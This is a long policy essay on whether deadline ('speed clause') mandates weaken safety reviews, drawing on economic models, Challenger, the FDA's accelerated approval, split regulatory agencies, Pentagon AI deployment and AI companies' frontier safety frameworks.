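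Few releases are completely irreversible, so what matters in practice is how much harm a later recall would prevent. Suppose the developer in the worked example can recall a defective product at no cost once the defect becomes apparent. Releasing a flagged product is then better than holding it if the recall prevents more than about 78 percent of the harm. A recall might prevent that much if the product is office software that the developer can update overnight. Withdrawing thalidomide did not, because it could not help children already born with deformities. Recalling an AI model that anyone can download would not either, because the developer has no way to collect the copies.

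The argument has limits, several of which its proponents point out. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the uncertainty, so a reviewer who asks for a hold should be able to say what she expects to learn from it. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Fisher and Hanemann apply the reasoning to pollution, where a government that waits to act may lose a lake permanently. Similarly, a patient may die before a drug arrives. Economists also don't know how large the gain from waiting usually is. The OECD found few estimates, and in one, for forests in Costa Rica, the gain mattered less than questions about what the forests were worth.

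A deeper objection is that society may learn very little by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives at the same rate whatever anyone decides. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that gradual adoption is best when society learns about a technology's risks over time. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) argues that this result depends on people being able to learn about the risks without using the technology. In Gans's model, people can discover harms only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

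Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 40 percent chance of also doing damage of 3 in each. Over one period, it isn't worth adopting, because the expected result is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. But in Gans's model, full adoption in the first period reveals any harm, and society can then stop. If the technology proves safe, which has a 60 percent chance, society gets another 1 in the second period. Discounted to nine-tenths, that adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the expected result, so immediate adoption comes out ahead by 0.34. If society can't reverse adoption, however, the damage continues in the second period, the total falls to −0.38, and even a smaller trial loses on balance. So Gans's reply works well only where people can both notice the harm and withdraw the product.

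In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast a company may scale up a technology and which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. In their account, restraint now keeps open the option of halting later. The policy is milder than a hold because some use goes ahead and people learn from it, but it still requires someone with the power to slow the company down.

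### What developers find out when approval is easy

So far the amount of evidence has been fixed, but the developer usually pays for it and may pay for less if less is enough. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, treat approval as a form of persuasion. In their model, a developer pays for research as it goes along, publishes every result, and earns the same from approval whether the product is good or bad. An evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both start with the same estimate of the chance that the product is good, and each result raises or lowers it. The developer continues until the estimate is high enough to win approval or so low that more research isn't worth its cost.

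In the weakest arrangement they consider, the developer asks for approval once, and the evaluator must say yes or no on the evidence presented. She approves as soon as her expected gain covers her expected loss, which is the same release threshold, B/(B + H). The developer therefore stops its research when the estimate reaches that threshold. Because the evaluator is then indifferent between approving and refusing, the research on average brings her no benefit. If the estimate is favorable enough from the start, the developer does no research at all. In the worked example, with a 5 percent chance of a defect, the evaluator would rather release the product than hold it, so a developer of this kind would never run the test that is worth 1.86.

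If the evaluator can send the developer back for more evidence, she demands a higher estimate before approving. At the old threshold, she gains nothing on average by approving, so she loses nothing by waiting and may learn something. Henry and Ottaviani compare this arrangement to the FDA's powers under a 1938 law. In a third arrangement, which they link to a 1962 law, the evaluator commits to a standard in advance and sets it somewhat lower than she would otherwise insist on, so that the developer doesn't give up too early.

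A no-hold rule gives the evaluator less power than any of these arrangements, because she can't even refuse. A developer that does research only to persuade her would have no reason to do any. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani obtain that result in *Regulation with Experimentation* (2018) for an unregulated firm, which launches its product at once and never withdraws it. If this is right, the number of holds understates the value of being able to impose them, because developers do much of their testing to avoid one. A hold also doesn't have to end a project. In 2013, according to figures cited by Henry and Ottaviani, companies sent the FDA 1,410 applications to begin testing drugs on people. The agency put 8.9 percent on hold and eventually authorized half of those.

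Their model supports giving reviewers the power to say no, but it also shows that they can demand too much evidence. When the evaluator raises her standard, the developer abandons unpromising products sooner, including some that would have turned out to be good. If research were free and delay did no harm, a standard set in advance would give the best possible result. When research is expensive enough, society does better with the weakest arrangement, because the evaluator demands evidence without counting what it costs the developer.

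The assumption that the developer earns as much from a bad product as from a good one is also too pessimistic. A company that expects lawsuits or lost customers has its own reasons to test. Henry and colleagues find that making a firm pay for all the harm it causes gives it exactly the right incentives when it also collects all the benefits. When the public gains much more from a good product than the firm does, full liability would deter worthwhile products. They include drugs in this group and note that drug companies rarely face liability, whereas liability is important for aircraft.

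Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, study a firm that can spend its resources on developing a product or on finding out whether the product is harmful. The regulator can act only after the product is on sale. If the regulator would allow a product whose harm is unknown, the firm has no reason to investigate, because evidence of harm can only bring a fine. If the regulator can ban the product without proof of harm, the firm may investigate to avoid the ban, as long as the fines leave it some profit. But a regulator who cares more about consumers than about profits will sometimes use this power to ban worthwhile products.

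These results are theoretical, and real companies differ from the firms in the models in ways that could matter a good deal. Still, two quite different models predict that speed clauses will cause the largest loss of evidence where the developer pays for the tests, expects approval anyway, and would bear little of the harm. An AI company that reviews its own AI systems pays for the tests, but whether it meets the other two conditions depends on its customers, its competitors and the courts.

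### Whether reviewers stop looking

Critics of no-hold rules often add that reviewers who can't act on their findings will stop searching for them. The support for this claim is weaker. Henry and Ottaviani cite two related results, though neither is about safety reviewers. In Strulovici's (2010) model of voting, people who lose control over a decision have less incentive to gather information about it. Aghion and Tirole (1997) found that giving people authority can motivate them to learn more.

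The same logic could apply to reviewers. A manager with too few staff should assign them to tests that could change something over tests that can't. But reviewers have other motives. Some take professional pride in finding faults, some want a record that will protect them if the product fails, and some, like the Pentagon's test director, have a legal duty to report. A legal duty ensures that reports continue, but it doesn't determine how hard anyone looks for problems the law doesn't mention. This part of the argument remains a guess until someone compares what reviewers do under different mandates.

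### What can take the place of a hold

Defenders of no-hold rules reply that reviews have purposes besides stopping a launch. *From More to Better* (2026), on testing AI products, gives the example of a debugging test that helps developers find and fix a weakness in a coding agent. Whether that weakness should block the launch is a separate question, which depends on how often users run into it and how serious the results are. But some tests act as guardrails, and a rare but damaging failure might be enough to stop a launch even when average quality has improved.

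Conditions are the most direct substitute for a hold. In the worked example, a condition that costs 2 would have to remove about 89 percent of the harm to be as good as a hold, and would not be worth imposing if it removed less than about 11 percent. Compliance matters as much as design. If only half of users obey the condition that halves the harm, and its cost stays the same, the value of the test falls from 0.93 to 0.33. A warning does little to protect people who never chose to use the product.

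To set a condition, a reviewer also has to know roughly what is wrong. She can restrict a drug to patients with healthy livers if the trials showed liver damage. If she has found a fault that she can't yet explain, she doesn't know what the label should say or whom to exclude, and that is when a hold is most useful. The regulator in Figueroa and colleagues' model has a similar difficulty. He can impose fines, which may stand for warning labels or limits on use, only when he has proof of harm. After an inconclusive investigation, he can only allow the product or try to ban it. A cautious reviewer could limit the product to a small group of users until she understands the fault, but that would put it on hold for everyone else.

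A developer may also fix a reported fault voluntarily. If it always did so, the reviewer would not need the power to stop anything, and the test would keep its full value of 1.86. In the example, a developer that pays the whole cost of the delay will hold a flagged product only if it expects to bear more than about 22 percent of the harm. If it expects to bear less, it saves money by releasing the product but leaves everyone else worse off. A written record of the finding could raise the share it expects to bear, because customers or a court might later learn that it knew about the fault.

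Zhang and Esposito give a detailed example of voluntary repair in their study of an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for micro1, a recruiting firm. From late March to August 2026, trainers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. During that time, the firm made only three changes that affected the live system's behavior, on April 12, July 16 and July 29. By the study's rough estimate, an evaluation goes out of date after about five weeks, so the findings from late April were probably stale by the next change. The rate of critical failures, most of which were sound and picture out of sync, still fell from a peak of 6.3 percent to 2.5 percent. Zhang and Esposito can't tell how much the evaluations contributed, because the firm had no unevaluated agent for comparison and reliability also changed between updates. At best, the case supports a modest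 version of the reply, in which developers repair faults without compulsion but users meet many of those faults first.

Records and lessons for later products are real benefits of a review, but they make up for less of the missing power to delay than they seem to. Suppose a developer reads the report on one model and removes a defect that would have recurred in the next. The review has then prevented harm without stopping anything. But a reviewer who held the first model would have written the same report, and the developer would have learned the same lesson without exposing the first model's users to the defect. The exception is a fault that appears only in widespread use, as in Gans's model, where developers learn more by releasing earlier.

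Reviewers can work out in advance how much this argument applies to them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, recommends stating which results would lead to which actions, such as shipping the model or not, adding a safeguard, redesigning the model or monitoring it more closely. If a reviewer who cannot delay deployment lists the same action for every possible result of a test, she should either find someone whose actions would depend on the result or spend her time on another test.

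## The case that powers, staff and incentives matter more than the clause

Some people doubt that a speed clause changes what reviewers do, though most who argue over these clauses assume it does. They point out that reviews have failed disastrously where no rule required speed, and that some reviewers have taken their time despite orders to be quick. On this view, whether a review catches a danger depends less on the mandate's wording than on who can stop a release, how many people are reviewing it, and what happens to them if they object.

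### The night before Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol tried to stop the next morning's launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Their company made the shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints relied on rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping. The forecast low was 18°F, and the engineers feared that the rings would not seal in the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, recalls in *Telecon Meeting* that he had inspected the boosters from the coldest earlier launch and found that a lot of hot gas had blown past the seals.

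In a teleconference that night, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of that earlier launch. NASA's propulsion experts attacked the data, which NASA officials said "didn't hold together," according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The engineers could not prove that a colder launch would be unsafe, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. According to a teaching case from the Online Ethics Center, the company's vice-president for engineering had agreed to recommend against flying, then reversed himself under pressure from NASA and his own management. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

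NASA normally expected contractors to show that their hardware was ready to fly. The night before the Challenger launch, the people with doubts had to prove that it wasn't, although nobody had changed a rule. When data are thin, the outcome can depend entirely on which side has to prove its case. For example, an engineer who estimated a one-in-five chance of losing the shuttle could not have proved that it was unsafe, even though anyone who accepted his estimate would have refused to launch.

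The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the people with the power to stop the launch did not know Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still objected. They would very probably have waited, the commission found, if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, who ran NASA's propulsion center, said that the "reporting chain" did not require him to tell them. NASA had its own safety staff, but the commission was surprised that no one had thought to invite them to the teleconference about the launch.

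This is strong evidence that a review can fail without a speed clause. It is weaker evidence that such clauses have no effect, because NASA was already under great pressure to hurry. The agency was trying to reach 24 flights a year, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the commission's concern that NASA had downgraded safety and quality control as the pressure to launch grew. A flight target creates time pressure much as a speed clause would, even if it isn't in a reviewer's mandate. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, managers at NASA and Thiokol had also spent several years first failing to recognize the flaw in the joint, then failing to fix it, and finally accepting it as a risk of flying. By the time of the teleconference, the engineers were therefore opposing an established practice of flying with the flaw, as well as the launch schedule.

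### Seven months for ChatGPT

The Pentagon offers an opposite example. In January 2026, Hegseth's memo called for troops to have the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. On February 9, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that a custom version of ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the department's portal for AI tools. In June, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* that the company expected to launch it in early July. It launched on August 31, 203 days after the announcement.

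Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) gives the best account of the wait. Troops use the portal for sensitive but unclassified information, which they may not put into a commercial model, so engineers had to build a separate version. A former defense official who worked on such tests called the process "arduous." Staff have to find computing power, compile data for the model, and keep track of users with different security permissions. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out.

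So the delay came from both engineering and security review, and the available accounts don't give the number of weeks each took. The department had promised Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, for "early 2026," according to a news report carried by JTNC, a military networking office, and it reached the portal on the same day as ChatGPT. The same long delay for both suppliers suggests that the cause was the shared platform and its checks more than a fault in either model.

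Hegseth's memo listed "Authorizations to Operate," the approvals a system needs before it can run on military networks, among the blockers to eliminate, but the security checks went ahead anyway. Even on ChatGPT's launch day, users got GPT-5.4 Terra, with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra promised soon, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The portal had opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025, a month before the memo. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites reporting that this first rollout was hasty and caught some staff unaware. If the memo's wording had been decisive, one would expect the hasty launch to come after it and the slow one before.

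But the checks that survived were narrow. Both new models earned an accreditation for handling sensitive unclassified data. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* points out that this approval covers the environment and the information in it, not which model is more accurate or better suited to a task. A model that invented half of its citations could still pass. The case therefore shows reviewers holding firm on secrecy, where suppliers must pass a required check, but offers little evidence of how the department would treat a model that gave bad advice without leaking anything.

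Anthropic's Claude stayed off the portal for another reason. DefenseScoop reports that the company wanted a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on any lawful use. The Department of War memo, in which Hegseth called for the latest models, also ordered that phrase into the department's AI contracts, and this helped keep Claude out.

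### Seven empty posts

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division supports work across the department on making AI safe and trustworthy. By February 2026, it had filled three of its ten authorized posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The figures come from a report that Congress's auditors published in October. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog summary of that report, adds that one of the ten posts was for an AI ethicist. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization.

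The department's council for coordinating this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter setting how often it should meet. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told the auditors they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete.

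The timing supports the view that wording matters little. The council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office and more than a year before he signed his memo. Even with a full staff, the division would not have been much of a barrier, because part of its job was to promote adoption. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, officials described its task as speeding up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment and monitoring, while also streamlining regulatory barriers.

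Nine of the ten military services and agencies that the auditors surveyed had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and the department accepted the auditors' advice to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. But GenAI.mil already had 1.7 million users at the end of August, a large number for a central office of three people to oversee.

### Separating the promoters from the police

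If mixed incentives cause weak reviews, separating the conflicting duties should help. The United States has tried this several times, usually after an accident or a scandal.

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. In 1974, Congress abolished it and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no duty to promote the industry. But most of the old agency's regulatory staff moved to the new one, and many were still reviewing the same companies in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found traces of the old promotional attitude in the way the NRC regulated.

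The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is closer to a test of wording alone. Until 1996 it had a legal duty to promote air travel as well as to keep it safe. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida that May, killing 110 people, Congress removed the duty to promote but kept the agency intact. The FAA continued to let manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft, including Boeing's employees on the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee later found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. But flying on American airlines became much safer in the decades after 1996. Better equipment and the sharing of data on near misses probably explain most of that improvement, so neither it nor the crashes can be attributed to the change of wording.

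In the third case, the Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and regulated their safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. The Interior Department then split the agency into three, one for each job. Six years after the spill, Congress's auditors found that the new safety bureau had made little progress in fixing long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

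Offshore drilling also had a speed clause, which stayed in place after the Minerals Management Service was split up. The law gave the department 30 days to act on a company's exploration plan. After the spill, President Obama complained that this left no time for a proper environmental review and asked Congress to change it. People who cite the agency as a failure of incentives alone tend to leave out this deadline, which makes the case look like stronger evidence for staff and habits over structure than it is.

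### What the studies of divided agencies found

In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of regulation, combined a detailed case study of the Minerals Management Service with a statistical comparison of federal agencies, based on government ratings of their performance. Agencies that regulate and also do other work tended to rate worse, which supports the usual suspicion of combining the two. But these ratings are a rough measure, and Congress may give mixed duties to agencies that already have harder problems.

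In the case study, Carrigan found that the staff who collected oil money and the staff who enforced safety already worked largely apart before 2010. The conflict between those jobs, which critics had blamed for the spill, was therefore a poor explanation for the safety staff's failures. He put more weight on presidents, members of Congress and voters, who had wanted more offshore oil for years and had shown little interest in policing it. Splitting an agency doesn't change what those people want and can make it harder for staff with related jobs to coordinate.

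In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), law professor Eric Biber concludes that an agency will tend to neglect a goal that is hard to measure when it conflicts with one that is easy to measure. He starts from an economic model of employees with several tasks, who shift their effort to a task their boss can measure and rewards, and away from one she can't measure. He applies the model to agencies, drawing many of his examples from those that manage land and natural resources. A forest agency, for instance, can count the timber it sells much more easily than the wildlife it has kept alive.

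The same reasoning applies to safety reviews. Shuttle launches and the days until a model reaches the troops are easy to count, while an accident that a reviewer prevented leaves nothing to count. But Biber doesn't think breaking up agencies fully solves the problem, since somebody still has to choose between the timber and the wildlife. He suggests letting a second agency that cares about the neglected goal comment on the first agency's decisions or constrain them. Which of these powers it gets matters a great deal, because the first agency can still go ahead if the second can only comment.

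### A deadline for the nuclear regulator

President Trump created a test in the other direction in May 2025. His Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, requires the NRC to adopt fixed deadlines, including a maximum of 18 months to decide on a new reactor. The clock is to stop only when the applicant is at fault. The commission is to enforce the deadlines by capping what it can charge applicants for its staff's hours. Reviewers can still refuse a license, but a slow review would cost the agency money.

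An early result came in December 2025, when NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. They took about 18 months instead of the planned 27 and found no safety reason to refuse a construction permit. But their review was already about a year old when Trump signed the order, and a 2024 law had also pushed the NRC to work faster, so the order can explain only part of the time saved.

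An unbuilt reactor can't show whether the faster review missed anything. The 1974 law had taken promotion out of the regulator's mandate, and Three Mile Island suggests that the consequences of such changes, or their absence, took years to become visible.

### Who can stop an AI release

An AI company that reviews its own models can hurry its reviewers without a speed clause. Its safety framework shows how much protection they have. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides. A board committee oversees the process. When OpenAI made that committee independent in 2024, The Decoder reported that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Anthropic's May 2025 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a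 Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board.

The OpenAI committee has a formal power that the government's examiners lack. But it depends on management for its briefings, as NASA's top officials did, so it cannot act on objections it never hears about.

Both companies' 2025 texts also covered the case where a competitor releases a risky system first. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic reserved a similar right to lower its safeguards. Because a rival can trigger this waiver, the wording of a company's mandate could matter a good deal here. A careful company may prevent little harm by holding back while a careless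 one sells the same capability, which is a decent argument for the waiver. But if every company has such a provision, one reckless release could loosen all of the others' standards.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Independent oversight was among the weakest areas. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a release. Several measured a model's risk relative to what competitors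 had already released.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. An informal veto held by a respected head of safety would score nothing, though a reviewer who relies on respect is easier to overrule when an important launch is at stake. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could do much better by copying what others already do. California's SB 53 adds some outside pressure by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. That pressure is limited because the fine is small for such a company and a vague framework is hard to violate.

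*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, reaches a similar conclusion about the boards that some AI companies set up to advise them. It argues that a board's effect on releases depends on its members' expertise, its resources and whether its decisions bind the company. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced without consulting its ethics board that it would develop Taser-equipped drones for schools, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. No clause forbade the board from slowing deployment, but Axon was free to ignore it. The paper also warns that adding a review can backfire if other teams rely on it and check less carefully, which is a particular danger when the new reviewers have time for only a quick look.

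### When the clause does its work through the staff

Critics of speed clauses can reasonably reply that a clause may be the reason an office is short of people or has a head who never objects. Trump's nuclear order openly combined deadlines with staffing changes. He told the NRC to reorganize and cut staff, though he allowed for growth in reactor licensing, and to shrink its committee of expert safety advisers to the legal minimum. Three weeks later he fired one of the five commissioners. If NRC reviews get worse, nobody will be able to say how much of the decline came from the deadlines and how much from the departures.

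In his memo, Hegseth also ordered that measures of usage and mission impact should largely determine which AI projects get future funding, and that military exercises without meaningful use of AI should face a funding review. He told every part of the department to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit for AI roles. An official who reads these instructions will probably fill other vacancies before hiring an ethicist.

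Comparing agencies with equal staffing is misleading if a speed clause itself reduces staffing. Suppose an agency has ten reviewers who find ten serious faults a year. After a speed clause is introduced, five reviewers leave in frustration or lose their posts, and the remaining five find five faults a year. A researcher who compares this agency with another that has five reviewers and no clause will find no difference and may conclude that only staffing matters, even though the clause halved the number of faults found.

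Cuts to review staff can also lead to the clause, or both can come from a leader's desire for speed. Such a leader may cut the reviewers first and write the clause later. Hegseth ordered changes at the Pentagon's independent test office in May 2025, eight months before his AI memo, and GAO found that they included large cuts in civilian posts. The memo might add little in such a case, because the people who would have resisted it have already left.

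A case in which the mandate changed but the staff, budget and leaders stayed the same would help separate the two explanations. The closest is the FAA in 1996, when Congress removed the agency's duty to promote aviation. The new wording seems to have made little difference to how the agency dealt with Boeing. But removing that duty is different from ordering reviewers to hurry, and they may find it easier to ignore a missing phrase than a deadline.

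## Do speed clauses change the questions reviewers ask?

A reviewer who keeps her staff and her power to refuse can still miss a danger if someone changes the question she has to answer. The new question might be an easier one, such as whether a cancer drug shrinks tumors, which takes less time to check than whether it lengthens life. The scope might narrow, as when testers check a missile's aim but not its resistance to hacking. The burden of proof can also shift, so that when the evidence is unclear she approves unless somebody can prove harm.

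Congress deliberately changed drug law to give reviewers an easier question, and it loosened the process for setting the scope of weapons tests. AI companies review their own models without a speed clause, but their reviews can go wrong in similar ways.

### From longer life to smaller tumors

For an ordinary approval, a drug company usually measures a clinical endpoint, meaning how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. Under accelerated approval, it can measure a surrogate endpoint instead. The company chooses the surrogate, often with advice from the FDA, and writes its analysis plan before the trial starts. After the trial, FDA physicians, statisticians and other scientists check whether the drug changed the surrogate and whether that change is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. They also weigh the expected benefit against the side effects.

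Choosing the surrogate is the hard part. Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain that a surrogate has to predict how the clinical outcome will change after treatment, and a correlation between the two isn't enough to show that. Patients whose tumors shrink may live longer only because they were healthier to begin with, in which case a drug that shrinks everyone's tumors might not extend anyone's life. The FDA accepts some surrogates for ordinary approval because they have such a good record, such as LDL cholesterol for the risk of heart attacks and similar events. Accelerated approval also admits surrogates without such a record.

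The reviewer therefore has to combine two uncertainties. If she is 95 percent sure that a drug shrinks tumors, and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that this much shrinkage lengthens life, the chance that the drug lengthens life by shrinking tumors is 57 percent. A better trial of the surrogate can raise only the first number. She must judge whether the second is high enough. According to HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a review by the health department's inspector general, neither federal law nor the FDA defines the precise threshold for "reasonably likely." Two reviewers could therefore agree on 60 percent and still disagree about whether to approve the drug.

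A drug can shrink tumors without lengthening life if its side effects kill as many people as it saves. Suppose 50 of every 100 patients with a certain cancer die within two years. A new drug prevents eight of those deaths by shrinking tumors, but its side effects kill eight other patients, so 50 still die even though the scans look excellent. Tumors can also shrink for a few months and then grow back.

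Something like this happened with Avastin, which the FDA approved for advanced breast cancer in 2008. The evidence was a gain in progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer gets worse or the patient dies. No trial had shown that Avastin helped patients live longer overall, and later trials didn't either. Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute this partly to deaths from the treatment. They point out that surrogate measures like progression-free survival are used to predict benefits and give reviewers little information about harms, which doctors may discover at a different pace.

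Reviewers can also keep asking the easier question after the accelerated stage. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval based on progression-free survival between 2013 and 2017 and later received full approval. A third had not been shown to improve either overall survival or quality of life.

### What the inspector general found

Congress chose to let the FDA ask about surrogate endpoints, and everyone involved knows it. It is more worrying when reviewers switch to an easier question after seeing disappointing answers to the original one. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed or consulted 15 people about accelerated approval, and several considered it a bad sign when the pathway was used as a "salvage option" for a drug that had missed full approval.

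HHS OIG looked for such problems in the files of 24 drugs that had used the route and found concerns about three: aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease, eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and hydroxyprogesterone caproate (HPC) for preventing premature birth. The FDA approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both. For aducanumab and eteplirsen, it relied on analyses that were not in the companies' original plans. The aducanumab file also seemed to lack records of some meetings with the company.

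The case of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne, shows how much reviewers' questions can change. Duchenne is a fatal disease in which the lack of a protein called dystrophin makes boys' muscles waste away. The company first sought accelerated approval because patients moved better. The FDA decided that approval on that basis wasn't feasible and told the company it could focus on dystrophin instead. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that key FDA staff thought a dystrophin level of at least 10 percent would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but the trials found less than 1 percent.

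The review team concluded that this was too little, and the outside advisers voted 8 to 6 that the company had not provided substantial evidence of a meaningful effect on the surrogate. The head of the FDA's drug center approved eteplirsen anyway in 2016. She cited the lack of other treatments and argued that without approval the company would run out of money to research this and similar drugs. The funding argument may be a good reason to approve a drug, but it isn't evidence that a trace of dystrophin improves walking.

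Between 2019 and 2021, the FDA referred to its eteplirsen decision when it approved three more Duchenne drugs with similar effects on dystrophin. A reviewer of one of them found no clear evidence that it met the "reasonably likely" standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. By then, the practical question was whether the new drug did about as well as eteplirsen. HHS OIG counted these three drugs among the 21 that raised no comparable concerns, so its count of approvals that did raise concerns may understate how many later approvals a single generous decision can influence.

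The reviewers of HPC first asked for more evidence, then accepted a promise to collect it after approval. They doubted both the surrogate, a reduction in births before a certain week of pregnancy, and the single trial that showed it. The FDA turned the drug down at first and recommended more trials. In the third round of review, the statistician finally supported approval on the understanding that a later trial would address most of the remaining concerns.

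These findings don't show how often accelerated approval goes wrong. HHS OIG picked ten of the 24 drugs because people it interviewed had called them troubling, and the other 14 at random. It didn't judge whether any approval was correct. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) noted that the review found no malfeasance or systemic problems. All 24 drugs were approved under the same kind of waiver, so the waiver alone can't explain why a few reviews had problems, though it did give officials who wanted to approve those drugs an easier standard to apply.

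HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define when its internal council on accelerated approval must advise on an application. The FDA disagreed, and HHS OIG closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026. The FDA did carry out a second recommendation, to keep better records of its meetings with companies.

### What weapons testers leave out

Weapons testers plan their work around the requirements that officials set. If a radio must connect within five seconds in a moving vehicle, testers have to time it in one. Middle-tier programs are exempt from the usual process for setting requirements. They use a streamlined process that should produce an approved requirement within six months, according to PolicyRisk's summary in *Title 10, Armed Forces*. The exemption may matter less now, because the Pentagon replaced its old requirements process for all programs in January 2026, according to the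 *Policies and Guides Change Log* from the Defense Acquisition University, the Pentagon's school for weapons buyers.

A middle-tier program still needs a test strategy, but the military service running it has more freedom over the strategy's contents. DAU's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* reproduces a 2019 Army directive that doesn't require the usual formal master plan. Instead, the weapon's developer, the test organization and a representative of the weapon's future users must all approve a strategy. Under the directive, officials are to use test results to refine requirements, which are expected to change during development.

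This can make testing more useful, because soldiers may discover that they don't need a feature a committee wanted years ago. But it can also let the Army change a requirement to match what the weapon already does. If a radio takes 12 seconds to connect and the Army raises the limit from five seconds to 15, the next test report will record a pass. Whether the change was sensible depends on what soldiers can do with a radio that takes 12 seconds, which a recorded pass doesn't show.

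The guidance partly protects against this. Before a demonstration that could lead to fielding, the service's test agency must get the Pentagon's test office to approve the plan, although the Pentagon replaced parts of this guidance in December 2024. The Army directive also requires middle-tier programs above certain thresholds to complete combat-realistic and survivability testing before they go beyond limited production.

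GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that eleven middle-tier programs have started since 2018 without identifying their critical technologies, the new or risky parts on which the weapon depends. The Army's XM30 infantry vehicle program identified its critical technologies seven years after joining the middle-tier pathway, and several turned out to be immature. Reviewers can't check whether these technologies are ready until someone has identified them.

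The gaps extend to cybersecurity. Only four of 19 middle-tier programs told GAO they had completed or planned to complete the key cybersecurity assessments before moving to another pathway, as Pentagon guidance recommended. The year before, three of 12 did. Some of the others plan to test later, when flaws are usually harder to fix. But fewer of the Pentagon's ordinary major programs, which have no middle-tier exemption, did their cybersecurity assessments on time this year than last year. Staff shortages may be part of the reason, since 40 of the 48 programs GAO asked about staffing reported workforce problems.

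GAO also found that 18 of 40 programs had entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 with immature technologies. These technologies were probably immature already, and the services seem to have used the pathway to develop them, partly because the policy is vague about how ready technology must be. The Pentagon has agreed to tighten that policy. The lighter process has not reliably made programs faster. The program to give B-52 bombers new engines, for example, started in the middle tier and now expects to take 14 years to deliver its first usable capability.

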